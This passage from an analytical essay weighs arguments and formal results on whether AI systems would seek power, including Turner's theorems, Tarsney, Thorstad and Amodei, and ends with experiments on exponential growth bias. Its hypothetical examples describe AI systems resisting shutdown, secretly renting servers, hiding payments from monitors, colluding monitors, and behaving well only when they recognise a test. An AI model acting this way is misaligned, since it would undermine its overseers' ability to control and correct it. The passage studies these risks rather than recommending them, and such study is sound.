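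The model can represent this by raising the minimum value of complying. Suppose a moderately capable agent succeeds at seizing with probability 0.6, and complying is worth between 0.1 and 1 to it. The share of such agents that seize is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 56%. A much more capable agent succeeds with probability 0.9, but can also earn so much honestly that complying is worth at least 0.8. The share is now (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 50%, so the forecast should fall slightly even though the agent is more capable. Even an agent that was certain to succeed might not try. If seizing always does damage worth 0.05 and complying is never worth less than 0.95, no agent has a reason to seize.

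Carlsmith answers a related criticism by arguing that people behave differently when power becomes easy to get. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is right, but collecting a cheque isn't usually illegal, so the example is much stronger evidence that capable systems will acquire resources than that they will steal them.

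How much an AI system can gain honestly depends on what people can offer it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this as a negotiation between the human population and the population of AI systems. If the negotiation fails, both sides may lose something in the resulting conflict. If the AI systems lose nothing, failure leaves them as well off as if they had all the resources and no help from people, so they have no reason to accept an agreement that gives them less than that.

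AI systems that could gain more by conflict can also gain more by agreement. Suppose cooperation produces a total of 1 to share, conflict would leave humans with nothing, and the two sides split evenly whatever cooperation adds. If AI systems could get 0.1 by conflict, cooperation adds 0.9, so they end up with 0.55 and humans with 0.45. If they could get 0.9 by conflict, cooperation adds only 0.1, so they end up with 0.95 and humans with 0.05. The AI systems do better by agreeing in both cases, so a forecaster who predicts no seizure is right both times. But a forecaster who mistook the second case for the first would expect AI systems to acquire 0.55 when they would acquire 0.95. Barnett's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt violent takeover than to doubt instrumental convergence. Barnett accepts roughly this distinction, and says that the argument doesn't address a peaceful takeover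 in which people voluntarily hand over control.

People's own forecasts can also change the payoffs. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), human authorities choose whether to trust an AI system or shut it down first, and the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the system would lose by confronting them, trust and cooperation are the stable result. If it would gain or break even, the authorities expect betrayal and act first, and the only stable result is conflict. A small change in capability could therefore switch the outcome between cooperation and conflict. The system's payoff is also zero if the authorities shut it down when it would have cooperated. In the small model, a system that expects this has a v of zero, so it has a reason to fight at any chance of success above zero. Exaggerated fear of a system's capability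 could therefore make the feared behaviour more likely, provided that the system knows about the fear and can still act.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

The small model assumes a spread of v. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, instead derives a tendency to seek power from the structure of the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can take actions that move it to other states. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step.

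Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To calculate the power of a state s, one takes many reward functions, works out the best total the agent could reach from s under each, and averages:

power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over reward functions of (best attainable total from s − reward at s)

The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

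Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever and gets ½ per step on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which is ⅔ on average. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10. Each extra state adds less power than the one before, because the best of nine random numbers is on average already close to the maximum.

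Turner and colleagues need a separate argument to show that most goals favour going where the power is, because higher average power doesn't guarantee it. They count the ways to rearrange the rewards. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: off, room A or room B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards to the states. Off gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on.

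The general proof pairs each assignment that makes off the best state with one that makes room A the best, by swapping the rewards of off and room A. Assignments in favour of off therefore can't outnumber those against it, and the assignments that make room B the best are left without a partner. The argument works for any reward function with a single best state, and the theorem covers many environments that are more complicated than this one. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who moves into a ghost is stuck in one final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards, it is therefore optimal not to die straight away, even though hardly any of these assignments resemble the game's actual score.

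An agent's capability determines which states it can reach. If the accounting system cannot stop a technician at the switch, it ends up off under every reward function. If it has one way to stay on, and off and on are the only two final states, half of all reward functions favour staying on. If it can reach nine different final states in which it is still running, the share is 9/10. Turner and colleagues include this condition in their conclusion that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". A forecaster who thinks the system cannot prevent deactivation can therefore accept the theorem and still put the chance of resistance at zero. As with the codes of the lock, however, the exact share depends on how one counts. Someone who divides "running" into a thousand states gets a figure close to 100% without learning anything about the system.

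An appendix on agents that fall short of the optimum is more directly relevant to the second claim. Anyone could buy next week's winning lottery ticket, but people can't win at will because they don't know which ticket it is. The appendix therefore measures power by what an agent knows how to do. It describes an agent that can go left or right and then must choose one of an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

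An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn how to reach both states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost never find the two rare ones. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, its power at the start is ½ while it knows nothing and acts at random, ¾ once it can choose among the three easy states, and ⅚ if it can reach all five. The agent gains power by getting better at search, without receiving more resources.

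The improvement also changes which direction gives the agent more power. The weaker agent knows of two states on the left and one on the right, so it has more power if it goes left. The stronger agent can find all five states, three of which are on the right, so it has more power if it goes right. A forecaster who underestimates the agent might correctly predict that it will seek power but be wrong about where. In the accounting example, the forecaster might closely watch the company's purchase orders while the system looks for a flaw in the cloud provider's billing.

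Another appendix shows that the option leading to more power, as the paper defines it, is not always the one most goals favour. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of ¾ and going north-east leads to a state with a power of only ⅔, yet north-east is the better choice for two-thirds of random reward functions. Similarly, a large hub airport gives travellers access to more cities than a small one, but most of them won't change planes there if they can fly direct. A capable agent may know how to get more power and still not seek it, because doing so would be a detour from its goal.

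Turner and colleagues caution that real agents rarely have optimal policies or see their whole environment, and that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects that counting rearranged rewards reveals little about the agents people will actually train. Still, the theorems describe one way that underestimating an agent's capability can lower a forecast, which is by leaving out options the agent really has.

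### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney drops this assumption and lets the agent value final outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected utility. An agent's position gives it a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent has more power if this set is larger.

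Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another in advance, must give every set of goals of nonzero size some chance of being drawn, and must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything. In the first four propositions, Tarsney compares two options, one of which offers more power in some sense.

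| Proposition | What the more powerful option offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every lottery that the other option offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose it |
| 2 | The same, with room to improve on each of the other option's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| 3 | As in 1, but only after one swaps the names of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
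| 4 | As in 2, but only after one swaps the names of some outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

Proposition 2 is the strongest. If extra servers let the accounting system raise the probability of whatever outcome it wants, it has reason to prefer having them under nearly every goal. Survival mostly fits the same pattern. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, which it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information fits a weaker pattern, since an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have before. But most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney concedes that options will rarely if ever stand in the relations that propositions 1 and 2 require.

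Swapping names, as in propositions 3 and 4, allows more comparisons. An agent that can travel to any of five cities has more power in this sense than one that can travel to either of two others, even though no city is on both lists. But the resulting prediction is weaker, because some agents will badly want to go to one of the two.

Even proposition 2 concerns power that an agent can get without risk or sacrifice. Tarsney notes that an agent to which it applies will also accept some risk to get the power, if the risk is small enough. How small depends on the agent. Suppose its prospects are worth 0.7 without the servers, 0.8 with them, and 0 if it is caught trying to get them. It should try only if its chance of success is above 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 95% and 80% can agree that the agent would like the servers but disagree about whether it will try to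 get them.

Proposition 5 rules out a single scale of power on which agents would lean towards the higher of any two options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to ½, with ⅙ for each of the rest.

An agent that is easy to please thinks three of the outcomes are perfect (worth 1) and one is terrible (worth 0). It gets an expected value of 1 by eliminating the terrible outcome, but only ⅚ by raising the probability of a perfect one. An agent that is hard to please thinks one outcome is perfect and three are terrible. It gets ⅓ by eliminating a terrible outcome and ½ by raising the probability of the perfect one. So which option random agents tend to choose depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please, and we can't tell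 that without knowing more about their goals. Even if we knew exactly what a system could do under each option, we still wouldn't know which one it would choose.

No position can be better for an agent than absolute power, whatever it wants, because it could then bring about any outcome with certainty. Nobody could have quite this much power, but Tarsney shows that being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be nearly as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore a much better guide to the behaviour of agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, unless they expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it.

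In a world with many rivals, even the strongest agent can't hope for power that nobody can resist. Trying to gain power there is usually dangerous, and it means giving up other things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting how agents in such a world will behave. Much of the disagreement about power-seeking could thus arise because some people imagine a single system that nobody can resist, while others imagine thousands of systems that keep one another in check.

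Tarsney doesn't calculate how often agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would leave them much worse off, and regards this as the most interesting calculation still to do. It would require good assumptions about how the utilities of real AI systems are distributed. The small model also lacks such assumptions, since it spreads v evenly between 0 and 1 without justification.

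### What a capability estimate can change

A forecaster who learns that a system is more capable than expected should normally raise the estimates of p, of the number of ways the system could succeed, and of the number of outcomes it can bring about. Time also matters. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computers might help, but hacking into them could take too long. If the system can hack into them in one minute, the deadline no longer rules this out.

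None of this requires the system's final goal to change, and we can infer little about that goal from the system's capability. A system that cares only about the next minute, or that strongly objects to taking things without permission, may keep behaving well at almost any level of capability. Tarsney admits that a strong enough aversion to power-seeking would defeat even proposition 2, although someone who knows nothing about a system's goals has no more reason to expect such an aversion than an equally strong attraction.

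The chance of hiding a payment depends on the capability of both the system and whoever checks the bills, so it also matters whose capability the forecaster has underestimated. If another AI system does the checking, and the forecaster has underestimated both by the same amount, p may already be about right. Carlsmith expects that by the time anyone builds a superintelligent system, slightly weaker ones will have improved cybersecurity and monitoring. But if the monitoring systems help the system they are watching, their capability raises that system's chance of success.

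Suppose, finally, that the accounting system can ask for the servers. Having them is worth 1 to it and working without them is worth 0.6. If it rents them secretly, it has a 90% chance of getting away with it, and otherwise the company shuts it down, which is worth 0, so renting secretly is worth 0.9. If the company approves 80% of such requests and a refusal has no other consequences, asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is better for the system than renting secretly. If the company approves only half of them, asking is worth 0.8, and renting secretly is better for the system. A forecaster who thinks the system has only a 5% chance of getting away with it will predict that it asks in both cases. That prediction is wrong when the company approves half of requests, and right only by luck when it approves 80%.

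## Whether a useful subgoal will be pursued

Suppose the accounting system could rent its thousand servers in secret and be certain that nobody would ever find out. A forecaster could believe it had this ability and still expect it not to rent them, much as we expect most employees not to steal from an unlocked till. Several philosophers and the head of a leading AI company doubt instrumental convergence for reasons of this kind, which don't depend on a low estimate of what AI systems can do.

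### Useful, pursued and catastrophically pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three statements that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Useful*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals.
- *Pursued*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophically pursued*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

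Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals. But Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The guarantee already puts the chance of success at 100%, so greater capability could not raise it. Most people want some money and few would rob a bank for it, but catastrophic pursuit, such as trying to rule the world, is rarer still. Thorstad attributes this partly to people expecting to fail and partly to their finding world domination rather unappealing.

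Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. A state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without ever reconsidering their aims. A single agent that behaved like this could be enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody was able to stop it.

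Unlike Thorstad's bank customer, the agent in Carlsmith's argument for power-seeking is already doing things its designers didn't intend, "in pursuit of problematic objectives". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* quotes Carlsmith as saying that such an agent will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things equal. Thorstad replies that objectives can be problematic to very different degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but to be willing to disempower humanity, it would have to give that harm far too little weight, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm.

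Whether a system will accept the harm a subgoal causes depends partly on how capable it is. If a takeover would get it only slightly more of what it wants, a modest concern for people may deter it. The same concern may not deter a system that would get a trillion times more, provided it keeps valuing larger amounts. So a forecaster who has judged a system's values correctly can still mispredict what it will do by underestimating how much it could gain.

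### What counting goals can show

Turner and colleagues proved that most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on, which seems to avoid the need to know what an agent values. Thorstad tests this argument by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland contains 98 states, and the agent could instead settle in one of two rooms outside. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and every state is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose Dreamland 98% of the time. So the reasoning used to predict that agents will resist shutdown also implies that nearly all of them will choose Dreamland.

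If this prediction is right, there is an easy way to make AI systems safe. A more natural response is that a sophisticated agent wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, so the 98 states should be treated as one. Thorstad sympathises, but points out that this gives up the style of argument that produced the theorem's warning, because the number of states now depends on what the agent cares about. Defenders could still say that the world outside differs from room to room in ways that matter to many agents, whereas different counts of sheep are much alike. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely.

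Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how it will act. Thorstad gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them the best act is a crime. This doesn't mean Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because Thorstad's actual values were much more likely than the rearranged ones. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't change this. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a system with a reasonable ability to learn values and reasonably good training, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist shutdown.

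How reassuring this is depends on what the training covered. The accounting system's developers may have rewarded it for a million honest entries. But if it could never rent a server during training, those rewards may have done little to determine what it will do when it can. As Bales and colleagues note, developers can't train a system on every situation it might face. Capability therefore matters even to a forecaster who cares only about motive, because a more capable system will more often face situations in which nobody has tested its motives.

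Tarsney replies to the critics, including Thorstad in an earlier version of *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that a random draw of goals represents our ignorance. This is a good reason to use a random draw if we are ignorant. Tarsney acknowledges giving no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. The case for catastrophe also needs the premise that developers can't be very confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained out a default tendency to seek power. Tarsney thinks that if this premise is right, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

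Thorstad could accept all of Tarsney's proofs and still disagree about how much developers know. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions and training will constrain those goals. Instrumental convergence could be true of most possible goals and still be irrelevant to the ones these systems develop.

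Tarsney also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power will take it from anyone. In his example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, so the pursuit of power becomes catastrophic only if the agents' goals also conflict.

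### Which subgoals are convergent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also draws an agent's goals at random but finds much less convergence. Gallow's agent values each possible course of events independently of the others. If the agent has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options, or a series of decisions, three biases appear.

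The agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with a single certain outcome is worth whatever value the agent happens to place on that outcome, which may be very high or very low. An option with an equal chance of four outcomes is worth the average of four random values, and averages tend to lie near the middle. When there are three or more options, the predictable one is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

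The agent also leans towards having more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today or choose from four others tomorrow. If the values of all five come from the same distribution, today's prize has a one-in-five chance of being the best, so the agent will wait 80% of the time. For similar reasons, it leans towards keeping its current goals. If it keeps them, it can choose between two outcomes, and if it changes them, it will get a third. One of the first two will be the best in two cases out of three. This last bias is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

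Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. An agent that improves its own mind may be less able to predict what it will do next, which leaves more to chance. Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same decision again if it survives. Gallow argues that, other things equal, an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

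Gallow and Tarsney get different results largely because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney's strongest propositions apply when an agent can reach the same outcomes with or without extra power. Gallow would count an accurate ledger produced with a thousand rented servers and one produced with none as two outcomes, and the value an agent places on one would be unrelated to the value it places on the other. This allows for agents that care how they reach their goals, as in Thorstad's example of robbing banks. But a system trained to keep accounts presumably values an accurate ledger in both cases, so this is a strange way to describe it. Bales and colleagues accordingly criticise both Gallow's use of random desires and the usual arguments for convergence, because neither is based on a close look at the goals that future systems are likely to have.

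Gallow also responds to the claim that a superintelligence would seek resources because getting them would have so little downside for it. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good response when the downside is having to lie or break a rule, but it is weaker when the downside is the time needed or the risk of failure, because those would matter to almost any agent with a task to finish, and greater capability can reduce both.

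In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, questions even the claim that extreme amounts of resources are useful for almost any goal. An action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be under some baseline. Doing nothing, an obvious baseline, gives odd results. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing after applying, then doing nothing is the best way to get it, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin therefore compares each action with a specific alternative.

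A claim that a subgoal is useful can be more or less alarming depending on what the subgoal is compared with. A man is more likely to achieve almost any goal if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, but this should worry his neighbours only if he is likely to run out of other food. Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI system will rarely have to choose between those two. The worrying claim would be that extreme amounts promote almost any goal better than moderate amounts do, and Sharadin says this is false. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

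Bostrom's paperclip maker is a partial counterexample, because each recount of its paperclips could make success very slightly more likely. Sharadin suspects that reasons of this kind are extremely weak, which seems right, but a weak reason can be enough to act on if nothing opposes it. Some goals also have no natural limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and a company could easily give a system one by telling it to maximise profits. Sharadin replies that an argument meant to apply to almost any goal can't rely on a particular kind of goal. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's argument, but a forecaster who knows that a system has an open-ended goal can use that knowledge.

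### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei does not seem to underestimate capability. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and says that AI of this kind could be as little as one or two years away.

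Amodei rejects the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power. He thinks it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. It assumes, he says, that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers have found them to be much more psychologically complex. But he accepts a more moderate version of the worry, that as models become more capable, some of their behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. He considers the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability dangerous even if disaster is not certain.

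In a reply collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Yudkowsky denies ever having assumed a single goal. He says that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give exactly the same results as one that wants only paperclips, and that the single-goal case is just easier to explain. He is right that the number of goals makes little difference if they are all for objects that a system could want more of, as in his examples. But if one of the hundred goals were a strong wish not to take anything without permission, the results could be very different.

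Mowshowitz expects the psychological complexity to disappear. He thinks it helps current systems cope with their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced system will lose it and act more or less optimally, as people do in a narrow field once they are good enough at it. The comparison with people supports only part of this, because a chess player who improves will drop bad habits at the board but usually won't start cheating.

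A programming agent might understand that taking over a data centre would make it more likely to finish its software, yet keep writing code, because its training reinforced writing code rather than doing whatever makes success most likely. One objection is that somebody else could build a system that does pursue such subgoals, and that it would be more powerful. This is a reason to expect at least one power-seeking system eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular system to seek power.

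Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objects that Amodei has reversed the burden of proof, since developers ought to show that their project won't destroy the world. This is a reasonable requirement for building a dangerous machine, but it doesn't give forecasters the probability they need. Amodei doesn't give one either, and says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

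### Whether weak systems are a test

Mowshowitz's reply implies that good behaviour by today's systems is little evidence about stronger ones. This is partly right, because an agent with no realistic chance of seizing anything will behave well whatever it wants. But the same reasoning could be used to dismiss every well-behaved system as too weak to count as evidence.

Some of Amodei's critics say that a system which doesn't seek power in some form can't be powerful enough for what people want it to do. If they mean this as a definition, no observation could refute it. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as powerful enough, for instance by listing tasks the system must be able to complete, and how often they expect such a system to seek power.

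Suppose a forecaster thinks it 50% likely that strong systems seek power by default. If this hypothesis is true, a weak system will behave well in a given test 95% of the time, and if it is false, 99% of the time. Good behaviour should then lower the forecaster's probability only to 49%. A strong system would behave well only 20% of the time if the hypothesis were true, and still 99% of the time if it were false. Good behaviour from the strong system should therefore lower the probability to about 17%, which is substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

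A strong system might notice the test and behave well for that reason. If the chance of this is 90%, good behaviour lowers the probability only to about 48%. Researchers would need a test that the system couldn't recognise, or some other way to learn why it behaved well. Nobody should want to run the most direct test, which would give a system a real opportunity to take control.

Supporters of the hypothesis also have to treat evidence from weak systems consistently. If they would count a weak system's theft of computing power as early confirmation, they have to count a weak system's honesty as at least slight evidence against the hypothesis, though one theft might be much more informative than one day of honest work.

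Thorstad makes a prediction that can be tested in the same way. When training leaves a system with a goal its designers didn't intend, the mistake may show only in new surroundings. For example, one simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become less common and less extreme as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Someone who expects convergence should predict that power-seeking will become more common as capability grows, at least among systems with similar training and a real opportunity to seek power.

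Thorstad's own evidence comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that Thorstad calls far from the best. Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, for good moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described it. Inferring that it would never carry out such a plan requires the further assumption that a system won't do what it knows is wrong, which needs as much argument as the assumption that a system will pursue a subgoal because it is useful. GPT-4o was also only answering questions, with no tools and nothing to gain. The agents that companies tested and deployed in 2025 and 2026 could act on their plans, so their behaviour is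 a much better test of Thorstad's prediction.

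## Experiments on how people judge growth and machine ability

Thorstad and Amodei doubt instrumental convergence for reasons that don't depend on underestimating AI. Experiments can help show whether other people underestimate AI. Many of the relevant experiments study exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth. If AI systems improve exponentially, people with this bias will expect too little of future systems even if they judge current ones correctly.

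### Extending a growth curve

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

A follow-up from 1977, Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, gives an example of such a series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 by 1980. A simple model describes the answers people give:

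answer = last value shown × (α × gᵝ)ⁿ

Here g is the true growth factor per step, and n is the number of steps ahead. β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α reflects a general readiness to name large numbers. Someone who extends the series correctly has α and β both equal to 1. In the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers. With α at 1, such a person would treat the index as growing by a factor of 1.2 a year and expect it to reach about 400 in 1980. For people who saw graphs, β was about 0.04, which gives a forecast of about 180.

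Seeing more data points did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*). The students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and therefore closer to the truth. But β, the measure of sensitivity to the growth rate, stayed near zero in every group, and only α, which scales the answers up or down, changed. Seeing a few widely spaced numbers apparently made the students expect a large answer without making them more sensitive to the growth rate. A general warning that AI is moving faster than people think could likewise raise people's forecasts without improving their sense of how fast it is growing.

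Falling series are much easier to extrapolate than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the correct value for 1980 is 3. Among the students who estimated that value, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter got it about right. The others estimated when the series would reach a given level, and even those at the weaker quartile were no more than two years late. People may therefore judge AI progress better from the falling cost of a fixed task than from the rising difficulty of the tasks a system can do.

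How growth is described also affects how people judge it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many infections a country with 974 cases would have after 30 days. They gave about 115 people a daily growth rate and about 110 others the equivalent doubling time.

| What people heard | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who showed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
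| 9% growth a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

For slow growth, using doubling times removed the underestimate, and the median answer was slightly too high. For fast growth, using them made the median answer 17 times larger, but still only about a quarter of the correct answer.

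People are also poor judges of how well they estimate exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers. In three experiments with 1,565 participants, *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw case numbers in a table made better forecasts than people who saw them in a line graph, but were less confident. Knowing about the bias also doesn't seem to remove it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* tested this by asking people how they thought others had answered, and those who expected others to underestimate the growth tended to underestimate it themselves.

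Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines almost without bias but underestimated noisy exponential curves. A logarithmic scale reduced the error. But in a later experiment, reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, where many also misread the small marks on the axis. Someone who follows AI mainly through logarithmic charts could therefore expect too much progress.

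### Correcting the bias

For the second claim to hold, correcting the underestimate would also have to change a further judgement. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found an effect of this kind among Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were rising very fast.

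In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the past five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Before guessing, a random half of the participants in the second study read a short reminder that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants gave more accurate growth curves and were more supportive of social distancing (P = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). However, the reminder sounds like a warning, so it may have raised support by making the virus seem frightening or by hinting at what the researchers wanted to hear.

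The third study largely avoids that problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. One group answered directly and the other worked forward in five steps of three days. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173% higher than the direct group's, and its members showed more support for distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). A mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third, suggested that the higher estimates explained the extra support.

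Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this study in November 2020 with 128 students in Germany, 124 of whom they could include. They expected less bias because the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. They told the students that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 three days later, and asked them to estimate the number for 9 April. Students who were advised to double the number every three days, and were given space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142% higher on average than the rest.

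The effect on their other judgements was weaker. The students rated four measures on a ten-point scale, and those who had worked in steps were more supportive of contact restrictions (P = 0.037). The differences for partly online teaching, restaurant closures and compulsory masks were not statistically significant. If the exercise had no effect on any of the four ratings and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one difference passing the usual 5% threshold. But contact restrictions are the measure closest to social distancing, so the original result was most likely to reappear there. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10 to 15% of the original American participants answered carelessly, which would have inflated the average estimates.

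These experiments are a precedent for the second claim, because a lesson in arithmetic changed people's opinions about a policy. They are much less useful for the third claim. Support for distancing is not a forecast, so it can't be scored for accuracy, and the growth estimates did not necessarily become better forecasts. If 50,000 cases double every three days from 25 March, they reach 1.6 million on 9 April. The real number of confirmed American cases that day was roughly 460,000, because growth had slowed. A student who answered 500,000 would have been close to the real number, even though the answer would have shown a strong bias by the standard of the exercise.

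Fansher and colleagues point out that it can be reasonable to expect exponential growth to slow, because many real trends eventually level off. Correcting exponential growth bias will improve a forecast of AI capability only if the trend continues for long enough. Past forecasts of AI progress are better evidence on whether it will than experiments with number series.

### Predicting what AI systems can do

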